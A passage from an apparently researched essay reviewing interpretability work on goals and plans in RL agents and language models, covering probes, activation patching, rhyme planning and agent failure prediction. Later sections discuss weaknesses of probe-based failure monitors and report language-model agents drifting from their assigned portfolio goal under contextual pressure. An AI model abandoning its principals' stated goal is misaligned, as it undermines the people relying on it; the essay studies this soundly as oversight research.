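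The belief-state account helps explain a failure reported by Houthooft and colleagues, which Alver and Precup discuss. An RL² agent that had learned to make a simulated ant-like robot run forward could not make it run in the opposite direction. In the formula for bₜ(w), a task with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the agent observes. Real networks don't follow the formula exactly, but an agent may be unable to adopt a target during an episode if nothing like it came up in training.

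Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, examined the agents' memory directly. They chose ten prediction tasks and four tasks with two levers, all simple enough that they could calculate the best possible behaviour. When levers give a reward of 1 or 0 at fixed rates, an optimal agent needs to remember only how many times each lever has given each reward. Episodes lasted 20 steps, so the correct belief usually stayed uncertain for much longer than in the two-lever experiment above. After training, the recurrent networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents.

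The team then tested whether the two kinds of agent also had similar internal states. They gave both agents the same history and reduced the network's memory to its main directions of variation, keeping only as many as the belief state has dimensions. A few directions accounted for much of the variation in the memory. The team then trained one small neural network to translate the memory into the belief state and another to do the reverse. For each translation, they measured how close the translated states were to the real ones and whether both led to the same outputs.

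Translating the memory into the belief state worked well on both measures. In the opposite direction, the outputs sometimes differed noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the memory holds more information than the task requires. For example, the coin flips heads, tails, heads and tails, heads, heads lead to the same belief about the coin's bias, but the network's memory may still record their order. Several memory states then correspond to one belief, so the belief doesn't determine the memory.

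The translation from memory to belief is in effect a non-linear probe, and an untrained network is the right baseline for it. On the lever tasks, the translated states were often about as close to the real ones for an untrained network as for a trained one. The team suspects that a large random network gives almost every history its own pattern of activity, from which the translator can compute the belief itself. This closeness is therefore poor evidence that training produced a belief state on these tasks. The match in behaviour is better evidence, because a network can't act optimally after many different histories unless it responds to the information that the belief state summarises. However, the match doesn't show which activations carry that information, and the team did not intervene on the activations.

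### Putting a later memory into a new episode

An experiment in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* comes closer to testing whether an agent uses what it has learned. The agent explores a 10 × 10 maze but sees only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. When it reaches the goal, it returns to the starting square with its memory intact. After some repetitions it settles on a route, and its memory passes through nearly the same sequence of states on every run. The paper reports such closed loops, which it calls *limit cycles*, in three kinds of recurrent network, trained with two methods on mazes and video games.

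When the researchers disturbed the memory of a settled agent, the agent usually returned to the same loop. It sometimes took much longer to return in two of the games, where it must keep reacting to moving characters. An agent can therefore return reliably after a disturbance to a route it discovered only during the episode.

The researchers then used activation patching across time, copying the memory of an agent that had settled on a route into the network at the start of an episode. Agents that started with an empty memory most often took about 250 steps to settle on the best route, while those with the copied memory most often took about 50. The weights were the same in both cases, so the new agent could already use the memory and lacked only its content.

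To find out which part of the memory mattered, the researchers used *canonical correlation analysis*, which looks for combinations of activations that vary together with features of the agent's route. When they kept the combinations most closely related to the route and replaced the rest with random values, the peak stayed at about 50 steps. When they randomised only the closely related combinations, the peak returned to about 250 steps. This result also shows that a non-empty memory alone doesn't produce the benefit.

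The experiment is good evidence that the network uses information it acquires during the episode, although the researchers tried the transplant with only one kind of agent, in mazes. It is less clear whether that information is a target or a plan. The researchers selected the combinations by their relation to whole routes, and in a fixed maze with a fixed starting square, the goal's location and the path to it are hard to separate. One test would be to put the new agent on a different starting square and see whether it still heads for the goal. Another would be to transplant a memory from a different maze, since an agent that remembers a location should go to where the goal was in that maze. The paper also does not explain how the memory gets from its initial state to the loop, which is when the agent acquires its target.

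### Transformers that learn from a record of rewards

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 have decoded the task from transformers doing in-context reinforcement learning. The most relevant is *From Memories to Maps* (Fang and Rajan, 2025). Fang and Rajan trained a three-layer transformer to predict the best action from a given cell in a 5 × 5 grid with a hidden reward. The transformer receives its current cell and a record of another agent's mostly random walk through the grid. Each entry in the record gives a cell, an action, the next cell and any reward. Every new grid represents its cells with new lists of random numbers, so the transformer has to infer from the record how the cells connect.

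Once the record contained a single reward, the agent performed almost as well as possible. Even when the record contained only a roundabout path to the reward, the agent took the shortest route in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices.

Linear probes on the activations for the current cell could decode that cell's position by the second layer, usually to within one square, and the direction from there to the reward with high accuracy. The probes also worked in grids they had not been trained on. To test which information the network uses, Fang and Rajan blocked its access to selected entries in the record. In the second layer, hiding entries near the current cell or the reward made its choices worse, but hiding those along the path between them did not. The agent thus seems to compare the two positions and move toward the reward without retrieving a route.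 This is nearly the reverse of the chess result, where researchers could decode the steps of a plan but not the objective.

In a second environment, a branching maze of up to 127 places, the same approach gave a different result. The network seems to mark the entries that lie on the path from the entrance to the reward, working backwards from the reward. When choosing a move, it checks whether the current place is on that path; if not, it tends to go back towards the entrance. These marks are more like a plan than the direction in the grid is, so even similar networks may represent their targets differently.

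The study offers only indirect evidence about the start of the episode. When the record had one entry, the activations for different cells showed no spatial order, and a map of the grid appeared as the record grew. The map formed almost equally well when the researchers removed all the rewards from the record, so the network can learn the layout without learning where to go. To train and test the probes, they used only tasks in which the exploration reached the reward, so the results show that the target is decodable after the evidence is available. The results don't confirm that a probe would perform at chance before then, although it should, because the researchers placed the reward at random.

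Some designs give the agent's belief about the task its own module, which avoids part of the decoding problem because researchers know where to look. The belief network of Humplik and colleagues is one example. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran, 2025) describes another, a transformer that infers the task from observations and rewards alone and passes the result to a separate policy. However, researchers can't learn from such modules how an agent without one stores the task.

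Two studies of related models fit the pattern in the ten-cell example. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) uses linear probes to decode an agent's current subgoal from networks trained to predict sequences of behaviour. The probes became more accurate as evidence about the subgoal accumulated. They worked well from the middle layers to the last, but interventions worked best in the middle, so the layer with the best probe score is not always the best one to steer.

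*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) studies networks that predict the next symbol in a random sequence that any of several hidden sets of rules could have produced. In one type of network, a linear probe could identify the rules from the network's activations, but a probe for simple statistics of the sequence had no significant success. Patching experiments indicated that the network's prediction depended on the same activations, which the researchers interpret as a belief about the possible rules. The task has no rewards or actions, and the researchers averaged the probe's loss over all positions, which mixes early uncertainty with later knowledge.

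## A language model navigating a grid, before and after it reasons

Unlike the transformers that Fang and Rajan trained, which had to infer their target from a record of rewards, a language model usually gets its target in words. Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They gave the model a map of a grid and told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible. They then tried to read the map and the model's upcoming moves from its activations, before and after it reasoned.

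The map is a block of text with one symbol per square: # for a wall, _ for an open square, A for the agent and G for the goal. Each symbol is a single *token*, the unit in which a language model processes text. The model reasons, then answers with up, down, left or right. The researchers move the A and send the updated map in a new prompt that contains none of the earlier maps, moves or reasoning, so the model starts fresh on every move, as the chess network does.

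The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes without loops. The model chose an optimal move 97.3 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7 per cent on the largest. It made no mistakes on grids with no inner walls, but its accuracy in full mazes was 66.6 per cent.

### Rebuilding the grid square by square

The researchers recorded activations at an early, a middle and a late layer (7, 15 and 23), from three tokens at the end of the prompt that mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the model's. These tokens are the same in every prompt, so any information about a particular grid must have reached them from the map through the network's attention heads.

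A probe receives these activations, h, together with the coordinates (x, y) of one square. It gives a score to each of five labels: wall, open, agent, goal, and "padding" for squares outside a small grid. Asking about every square in turn produces a complete decoded map. The main probe has two layers:

scores = W₂ · ReLU( W₁ · [h, x, y] + b₁ ) + b₂

Here W₁ turns the activations and coordinates into 1,024 numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ turns the result into the five scores. The researchers compared it with a linear probe on the same input. Their conference slides give the results by grid size:

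| Grid | Two-layer probe | Linear probe | Goal recall | Goal precision | Exact goal square found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 72.4% | 20.3% | 99% | 30% | 80% |
| 9 × 9 | 69.4% | 28.7% | 93% | 18% | 52% |
| 11 × 11 | 74.7% | 31.6% | 83% | 15% | 37% |
| 13 × 13 | 70.7% | 27.6% | 94% | 9% | 40% |
| 15 × 15 | 69.0% | 39.1% | 87% | 7% | 20% |

The paper describes 39.1 per cent as the linear probe's average "in the same setting", right after giving a figure for 11 × 11 grids. According to the slides by Arghal and colleagues, the 39.1 per cent is for 15 × 15 grids and is the linear probe's best result. The probe's average over the five grid sizes is about 29 per cent.

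Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the grid non-linearly. The comparison can't support this, because of the way the linear probe receives the coordinates. Its score for "goal" has the form

score = w · h + u·x + v·y + b

The term w · h is the same for every square of a given grid, so if square (3, 5) gets a higher goal score than square (8, 2) in one grid, it does so in every grid, wherever the goal is. The linear probe would therefore do badly even if the activations encoded the goal's row and column linearly. To use that information, a probe has to combine h with the coordinates, which the two-layer probe can do. A fairer linear test would predict the goal's row and column from h alone.

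Two other results suggest that some of this information is encoded linearly. The researchers also trained probes to predict the number of steps to the goal, which requires no coordinates, and the linear probe did about as well as the two-layer one. Before reasoning, the linear probe's average error was 3.40 steps and the two-layer probe's was 3.16. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Represented but Not Used* that linear probes could recover the explored part of a 5 × 5 grid from language models' activations with very high accuracy.

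Overall accuracy is also a poor summary of these maps. The outer edge of a grid is wall, so always answering "wall" would score at least 49 per cent on a 7 × 7 grid, well above the linear probe's 20.3. Recall and precision for the goal are more useful. The two-layer probe labels the true goal square "goal" between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, but it also gives other squares that label. Each grid has only one goal, so recall divided by precision gives the average number of squares labelled "goal" per grid, which is about 3 on the smallest grids and 12 on the largest.

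These extra squares are mostly close to the real goal, and the researchers infer that the model represents the goal's location coarsely. Part of this apparent coarseness may come from how the probe was trained. The example commands in the code published by Arghal and colleagues balance the classes, so goal squares appear in training about as often as open squares. Suppose the activations are ten times as likely if a certain square is the goal as if it is open. In a grid with one goal and 50 open squares, the odds that the square is the goal are 10 to 50, so "open" is the better answer. A probe trained on balanced classes would put the odds at 10 to 1 and classify the square as the goal.

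The last column of the table is less sensitive to this problem because it uses only the square with the highest goal probability. That square is the goal in 80 per cent of the smallest grids and 20 per cent of the largest (15 × 15), where a random guess among the 169 inner squares would be right less than 1 per cent of the time. Even in the largest grids, the highest-probability square is on average less than two squares from the goal, so the goal's approximate location is decodable before the model has reasoned or moved.

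It is less certain that the probe has found an objective. The target was always the letter G, so a probe could learn to locate that letter whether or not the model was trying to reach it, just as the maze network's channels may only locate the cheese. One could test this by putting two letters in the grid and varying which one the prompt names as the target. A probe for the objective should then locate whichever letter the prompt names.

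### Moves that fit the real grid and moves that fit the decoded one

If the model chooses its moves using something like the decoded map, errors in that map should explain some of its mistakes. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on each decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 48 per cent were right on the decoded map for 7 × 7 grids, and 74 per cent for 11 × 11 grids. They take this as a sign that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

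The percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline for chance matches. In an open room with the goal diagonally across from the agent, two of the four moves are optimal, so a mistaken move would often be optimal by chance on a map with the goal in a different place. Running the same comparison with maps decoded from unrelated grids would show how much of the match is due to chance.

The researchers report the opposite comparison in an appendix, and it is less favourable to their account. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, 87 per cent were right on the real grid at size 7 × 7, and 61 per cent at 15 × 15. At every grid size, the real grid predicted the model's moves at least as well as the decoded map did. So when the probe misplaces the goal, the error is usually in the probe's decoding, and the model has better information about the grid than the probe recovers from these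 three tokens.

### What changes after the model reasons

The same three markers appear again after the model's reasoning, just before its answer. The decoded maps are clearly worse there. The slides give this comparison, whose first column matches the figures for 11 × 11 grids:

| | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Recall, walls | 68% | 68% |
| Recall, open squares | 81% | 51% |
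| Recall, agent | 85% | 55% |
| Recall, goal | 83% | 56% |
| Precision, agent | 21% | 5% |
| Precision, goal | 15% | 4% |

Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model goes from representing the whole grid to selecting its next move. This is plausible, but the model hasn't necessarily lost any information, because a transformer can still attend to the map in the prompt when it answers. The final markers may encode less of the map because the model has already chosen a move during its reasoning. The fall could also come from a change in how the activations encode the map. The paper doesn't say explicitly whether the second column comes from a probe trained on the later activations, and a probe trained only on the earlier ones would be at a disadvantage.

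The probes' estimates of the distance to the goal don't show the same decline. The two-layer probe's average error fell from 3.16 steps before reasoning to 2.67 after, and the linear probe's fell from 3.40 to 3.13. After reasoning, the linear probe also explained more of the variation in distance, but the two-layer probe explained slightly less. The information therefore seems to survive reasoning, but it may not become more accurate.

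A follow-up by some of the same researchers found a similar loss of detail. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, used a single 9 × 9 layout in which the agent must fetch a key to open a door. Before reasoning, their probe found the agent's exact square 34.8 per cent of the time and was within one square 95.5 per cent of the time. After reasoning, the figures were 13.1 and 60.8 per cent. (The goal stayed in the same place throughout, so these experiments could not include a probe for its location.)

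They also tracked the model's choice of move by interrupting its reasoning at many points and forcing an immediate answer. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 35 per cent to the move it would eventually make, not far above the 25 per cent of a random guess. In the last quarter, the average was 92 per cent. The preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through. In 753 decisions, the reasoning also stated a choice explicitly. The forced answers had nearly always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

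The model thus has its goal before it reasons but has generally not chosen its next move. Its reasoning resembles the Sokoban agent's thinking steps, which also change the plan without new evidence about the task. Unlike that agent, the model samples its words at random, so two runs from the same map can produce different reasoning and different moves. The written text also acts as a kind of memory. When Okcu and colleagues gave the model part of its reasoning from another decision, its forced answer tended to follow the transplanted text. Their edits to its activations during reasoning gave much less control.

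### Decoding the next ten moves

Arghal and colleagues also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations at the same two moments. A decoder that predicted the moves one after another could construct a plan by itself, basing each prediction on the last, for example by continuing in the same direction. To avoid this, they had it predict all ten moves at once. They counted a prediction of length N as correct only if the first N moves were all correct.

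| First N moves correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.3% | 53.9% | 25% |
| 4 | 13% | 9% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |

The next move is easier to decode after reasoning, while sequences of four or more moves are easier to decode before it. For sequences longer than about eight moves, both scores are close to zero. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the model represents a rough route before it reasons and mainly represents the next move afterwards.

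Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat. Someone who knew only that the goal was up and to the right, and chose randomly between those two moves each time, would get four moves right about 6 per cent of the time on an open route, and five moves about 3 per cent. The decoder has four transformer layers, so it could plausibly work out a likely route from the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, even if the model's activations contained no plan. To test this, one could train the same decoder on those positions alone and see how much worse it does.

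Another difficulty is that the labels are the ten moves the model actually took, and it reasoned afresh before each one without access to its earlier reasoning. It therefore could not have stored a route at the first step and followed it at the fifth. If the decoder predicts the fifth move correctly, the first activations may contain a route, or only the facts from which the model would later work out the same move.

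The decoder also misses a lot after reasoning, scoring 53.9 per cent even though the move is practically certain by then. In the follow-up study, forcing an answer at the last point tested gave the same move as the model's own answer in every case. However, the activations at the three markers need not contain the move, because the model can look it up in its written reasoning.

### Rotated grids and a useless key

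To test whether the model relied on incidental features of the grids, the researchers reflected them, rotated them by 90 degrees, swapped the start with the goal, and swapped rows with columns. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none had a statistically significant effect on performance in 300 pairs of grids. An agent that went to the same corner wherever the goal was, as the maze network often does, would do badly in many of these grids.

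The test could miss a weaker bias. Suppose the model were slightly better at moving up than down. Because the start and goal varied between grids, rotating a grid or swapping its start and goal would make some grids easier and others harder, and the average difference could be zero. The absolute values of the individual differences would be more informative.

In another set of tests, the grid contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. But 97.2 per cent of the model's moves in these grids were optimal, so mistakes towards the key made up only about 2 per cent of all moves. Random mistakes would also often go towards the key, because many squares have two moves that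 lead that way.

The third test had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected from a model with no preference. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, a difference too small to mean much with about 100 pairs of runs.

The model thus seems somewhat attracted to keys, but this attraction could come from its weights or from its input. It may have learned in training that keys are worth collecting, or it may be responding to the prompt for these tests, which includes the rules that keys open doors and that the agent must fetch the key first if a door is in its way. Removing these rules from the prompt, or replacing the K with an unfamiliar symbol, would help to distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the model has this tendency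 before its first move, although the only goal in the prompt is to reach G.

### Patching one layer or all of them

The tests so far don't show whether the model uses the activations that the probes read. To find out, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept only pairs in which the two grids shared no optimal move and the model moved optimally in both. They copied activations from one run into the other at four sets of positions: all the map tokens, only the tokens for the changed squares, the markers before the reasoning, and the markers after it.

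Patching a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 runs, but patching all the layers at once always did. In a control where both grids called for the same move, patching left it unchanged in all 144 runs.

The researchers conclude that the information behind the choice is spread across layers. The success of patching every layer adds little support for this, at least at the map tokens. A token influences later ones only through its activations, so replacing all the activations of the changed squares is nearly the same as replacing the squares in the prompt. The model would have to respond to that however it stores the information. The result at the markers would be more informative, but the paper doesn't report results separately for each place.

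The single-layer patches may have failed for several reasons. Other tokens may have already copied the goal's position by layer 7, the earliest layer tested. The model may also have relied on its written reasoning, which already stated the original move if it was left in place during the patch. The description is unclear on whether it was. The researchers also recorded only whether the chosen move changed, so a patch that lowered the original move's probability from 99 to 60 per cent would count as a failure. The log odds used in the chess experiments would have revealed that drop.

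In the maze network, by contrast, editing a single activation could send the mouse to a new target. All of that network's information about the maze passes through the layer that Mini and colleagues edited, so later layers have no other source for the cheese's location. GPT-OSS-20B, however, can draw on its prompt, its other tokens and its own reasoning. Single-layer patches can nevertheless work in language models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that patching the middle layers of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, reliably shifted its answers to spatial questions. The failure with GPT-OSS-20B may therefore be specific to the task or to the places and layers the researchers chose.

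Luo and colleagues found another case in which a model's activations contained more information than its behaviour suggested. They gave GPT-OSS-20B and two other models a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent could observe only the four squares around it, though it kept a record of what it had observed. From the model's activations, a linear probe predicted the distance to the goal after each move, based on the map known so far. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe and the model both picked the best move in 62.2 per cent of cases. In another 37.5 per cent the probe was right and the model was wrong, and the reverse happened in 0.1 per cent.

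The probe may be computing part of the answer itself, since the researchers trained it to give the right answer and the model had no such training. When a known obstacle required a detour, the probe did better than a baseline that counts the rows and columns to the goal and ignores obstacles. But it might still only be combining two simpler facts, for example, that the goal is to the left and that the square on the left is blocked. Adding vectors along the probe's direction had limited and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. Vectors based on how activations normally change when a square is marked as blocked or free worked more consistently, especially in later layers. As in Sokoban, the probe's weights may be a poor direction for steering.

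### Why the grid study doesn't test transfer across time

The model receives no feedback between the readings taken before and after it reasons. It hasn't moved, and the map is the same, so both readings belong to the start of the episode as defined for the other agents. The drop in map accuracy from 75 to 60 per cent therefore concerns the effect of the model's own computation, and doesn't show whether experience during an episode changes its goal.

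The code by Arghal and colleagues suggests a second comparison that resembles a transfer test even more closely. It trains the probes on single steps and tests them on complete walks to the goal, so a probe fitted on first steps has to work at later ones. But the prompt contains no history, so the tenth step is presented to the model just like a first step with the agent in a different square. We would expect the probe to transfer for the same reason that the maze network's steering vectors did: nothing has accumulated that could interfere with it.

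The researchers also tried giving the model its earlier observations and moves, in a grid where squares were hidden until it came near them. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. Its reasoning dealt almost entirely with the next step and hardly ever with its past moves. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked and went towards dead ends, so the researchers left this setting for later work. This setting is more relevant to adaptation because the agent has to find out where the goal is. Luo and colleagues' agents receive feedback during an episode, but the percentages above pool decisions from different steps, so they can't be used to compare early steps with late ones.

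### Planning a rhyme

Rhyming poetry is another setting in which a language model might plan ahead. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the second should end in a word such as "night", and a good writer would choose that word before starting the line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for this kind of planning in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They focused on the line break after the first line, where the model has the word it must rhyme with but hasn't begun the second line.

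Each model completed 1,200 couplets. Linear probes trained on 1,000 of them predicted the second line's final word well at the line break, about eight tokens before it appeared, but much worse at the tokens that followed. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a baseline using only word frequencies. The performance gap between the line break and the first token of the new line grew with model size. In Gemma-3, it rose from 11 points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

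A probe could succeed here without any planning. If the line break attends to the word "fright", its activations will contain that word's sound, from which the probe can guess a likely rhyme. Ma and Rui therefore took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied activations from one to the other. They measured how often the second line then rhymed with the new word. With all layers patched at once, the results for four of the models were:

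| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching every layer at the rhyme word is almost the same as changing the word, so the first column shows roughly how often a model rhymes with the new word. Patching at the line break had a large effect only on Gemma-3-27B. None of the other 13 models exceeded 7 per cent, although probes could also read the rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models. Those models seem to get the rhyme from the rhyme word itself when they need it.

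Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows information about the rhyme moving from the rhyme word to the line break. The rhyme word determines the outcome up to about layer 30. Its influence then drops sharply while that of the line break rises, reaching 63 per cent at layer 33. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one of these heads, or the top three together, had no measurable effect. Changing only the information that all five carry from the rhyme word to the line break switched 57 per cent of the completions to the new rhyme.

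The intervention results come from only five pairs of lines, with 20 completions for each, and the 95 per cent interval for the 63 per cent figure runs from 48 to 78. A larger experiment with steering vectors gave the same pattern. The zeros for the other models are good evidence that the line break doesn't control the rhyme on its own, but they would also occur if the rhyme depended on both the line break and the word itself, with the word taking priority.

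Other studies also find that models differ in when they prepare a rhyme. According to *What's the plan?* (2026), steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma2 9B, so a model doesn't need 27 billion parameters for this. The same steering doesn't change the rhyme in Llama 3.1 8B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) traces the computation behind the final word and finds that larger models do little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of the line, they detect that a rhyme is due and retrieve the sound from the first line.

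Even in Gemma-3-27B, the patches show control over the sound of the last word, but not over which word it is. The model could carry "rhymes with fright" across the line break and choose between "night" and "light" only when it reaches the last word. The representation would then be closer to an objective than to a plan. The model could form that objective before writing anything, because the prompt asks for a rhyming couplet and supplies the first line.

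## Language models over long contexts: probes fitted early and read late

In the grid experiments, the model received a fresh prompt for each move, so nothing from its earlier moves could interfere with a probe. Most language-model agents instead work from one growing transcript of instructions, actions and observations, and their activations at step 30 may depend on all of it. A direction that a probe learned at the start may represent something else by then.

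*Goal-Drift Probes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, examines an agent of this kind built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight language model. The agent does household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-only simulation, such as finding a mug, cleaning it and putting it on a shelf. It uses the ReAct format, writing a short thought before each action. Linear probes on its activations identified its task with 83.4 per cent balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. ALFWorld has six types of task, so if those are the classes, guessing would score about 17 per cent. Other probes predicted three steps in advance whether the agent would fail.

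### What predicts a failure

The paper scores these predictions by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes reached 0.989, and about 0.99 on types of task left out of their training. On two new collections of runs they reached 0.88 to 0.91, which is probably a better guide to how they would perform in use. Similar probes on Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 0.97 to 0.98.

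Predicting failure doesn't necessarily indicate goal drift, because an agent can search every cupboard for a mug and never find it without losing its objective. The paper also compares the directions that predict different kinds of failure. Their cosine similarities are at least 0.79, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular, and the paper concludes that they share a single "about-to-fail" axis. A shared axis is useful for warning of failure, but it makes the probe less informative about objectives. If some failures involve losing track of the task and others don't, a direction common to both can't be specific to losing track.

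The probe might also be picking up the length of the run. A successful run ends when the agent finishes, while a failing one can continue to the step limit, so the step number alone could predict many failures. It is easy to decode, too. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, recovered it almost perfectly from the activations of Llama-3.1-70B in the same environment. *Goal-Drift Probes* therefore removes it. The usual way to do this is to fit a straight line to each activation h against the step number t, and keep only what the line doesn't explain:

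residual = h − (a + b·t)

After this correction, the AUC was still at least 0.939 at every layer, so the probes must use more than a steady trend over time. They could still use timing, because subtracting a straight line from an activation that switches on at step 30 does not remove the jump.

Removing the step number also leaves in any information about how hard the task is. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two coding tasks, each attempted ten times by the same agent. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Suppose a predictor never looks at a run and just gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9. Over all 20 runs its AUC is 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5, because all ten attempts get the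 same score. In general,

pooled AUC = w × (AUC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUC between tasks)

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. In the main collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was below 0.07 per cent, so the pooled figure hardly depends on whether a predictor can tell a good attempt from a bad one. A predictor that knew only the failure rates reached 0.945 on one of them.

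They also trained linear probes on activations from two open models that had attempted each of 500 coding tasks ten times. Early in a run, every kind of monitor they tried, including these probes, scored only about 0.50 to 0.55 when comparing attempts at the same task. The comparison with ALFWorld is indirect, because the ALFWorld probes are applied just before a failure rather than early in the run, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that prediction improved as runs went on. But the ALFWorld probes' success on unfamiliar types of task doesn't rule out their explanation, since a model's activations may reflect how hard a task is, whatever its type. Testing this would require running each household task many times and comparing only attempts at the same task.

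### A held objective, or text the model can reread

The probes for task identity are more relevant to goals, since the task is the agent's objective. But the instruction normally stays in an agent's transcript, and the model can attend to it at every step. An accurate probe at step 20 may show only that attention has copied some of the instruction to the current position. Rereading may be how a language model keeps a goal. If so, the question is how much of the goal remains when the model can't reread the instruction.

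*When Attention Closes* (Dongre, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the same Qwen model and three others. In one task, the system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation) contained five facts that the model had to recall over 50 turns. The researchers restricted attention so that each token could reach back only 4,096 tokens, which put the system prompt out of range at around turn 20.

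| Model | Recall at turn 50, normal attention | Recall at turn 50, restricted attention |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 45.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 19.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.2% | 6.0% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 100% | 0% |

Qwen therefore seems to depend heavily on rereading the facts, though the restriction itself may have caused some of the drop. Dongre and colleagues consider the results for Mistral more reliable than those for the other models because its developers trained it with a limited window. The facts that Mistral still recalled may have come from its own earlier answers, if those were still within its window.

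The researchers also tested rules of conduct, which are closer to objectives than facts to remember are. With restricted attention, Mistral's compliance with a set of customer-service policies fell from 60.8 to 6.2 per cent, while LLaMA's hardly changed (79.7 to 78.2). So a model may lose one kind of instruction and keep another. Under normal attention, the average share of attention that reached the instructions fell by 27 to 48 per cent over the conversation but stayed well above zero, so a model can still attend to its instructions in an ordinary conversation of this length.

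After the facts had passed out of range, a linear probe could still predict whether Qwen would recall them, with an AUC of 0.98. It did no better than chance on the input embeddings, the activations before the first layer. Dongre and colleagues take this as a sign that information related to the goal remains in the activations. However, they trained the probe to predict success or failure, so it could score well by detecting that the model was about to get the answer wrong, even if nothing in the activations identified the facts themselves.

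Plans show a similar dependence on the transcript. Mehta and Datta asked a Llama-3.1-70B agent in ALFWorld to write out a plan before its second action. They then replayed the same history with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the activations before each later action:

contrast = 1 − cos(h with plan, h without plan)

The contrast fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. This doesn't mean that the agent forgot its plan in one step, because its written thoughts stay in both versions of the history and can repeat parts of the plan. The two versions also differ in length. In a less controlled test, the agent succeeded in 56.7 per cent of runs with its full history, 22.0 per cent with only the system prompt and the last four messages, and 20.7 per cent when it also kept the plan. The agent apparently did worse because it lacked the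 record of what it had seen and done. In another model, Qwen3-32B, the contrast grew over time instead.

An agent can also drift from its goal while the goal is still in the transcript. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions (*Technical Report*, later published as *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*). The models then came under pressure to pursue profits instead, through emails and news articles that contained no instruction to change the goal. The drift score is how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget invested in stocks that match the original goal. If an agent invests 80 per cent in such stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2.

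When the system prompt stated the goal plainly, drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 if the goal was low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 if it was profit. A more emphatic prompt reduced them significantly. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. In other runs, the instructions told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a step towards its real goal and then switch back. Agents drifted more when the first phase lasted longer, which looks like an objective picked up during the episode. Arike and colleagues report that drift increased along with the agents' tendency to continue patterns in the transcript, but they make no claims about the agents' internal states. These models are now old, but a follow-up paper, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), reports that newer ones are still vulnerable to pressure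 from their context.

### A direction fitted before the conversation

A probe fitted at the start of an episode can detect any later shift in a model's objective only if the probe's direction keeps its meaning as the transcript grows. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption for factuality rather than for goals.

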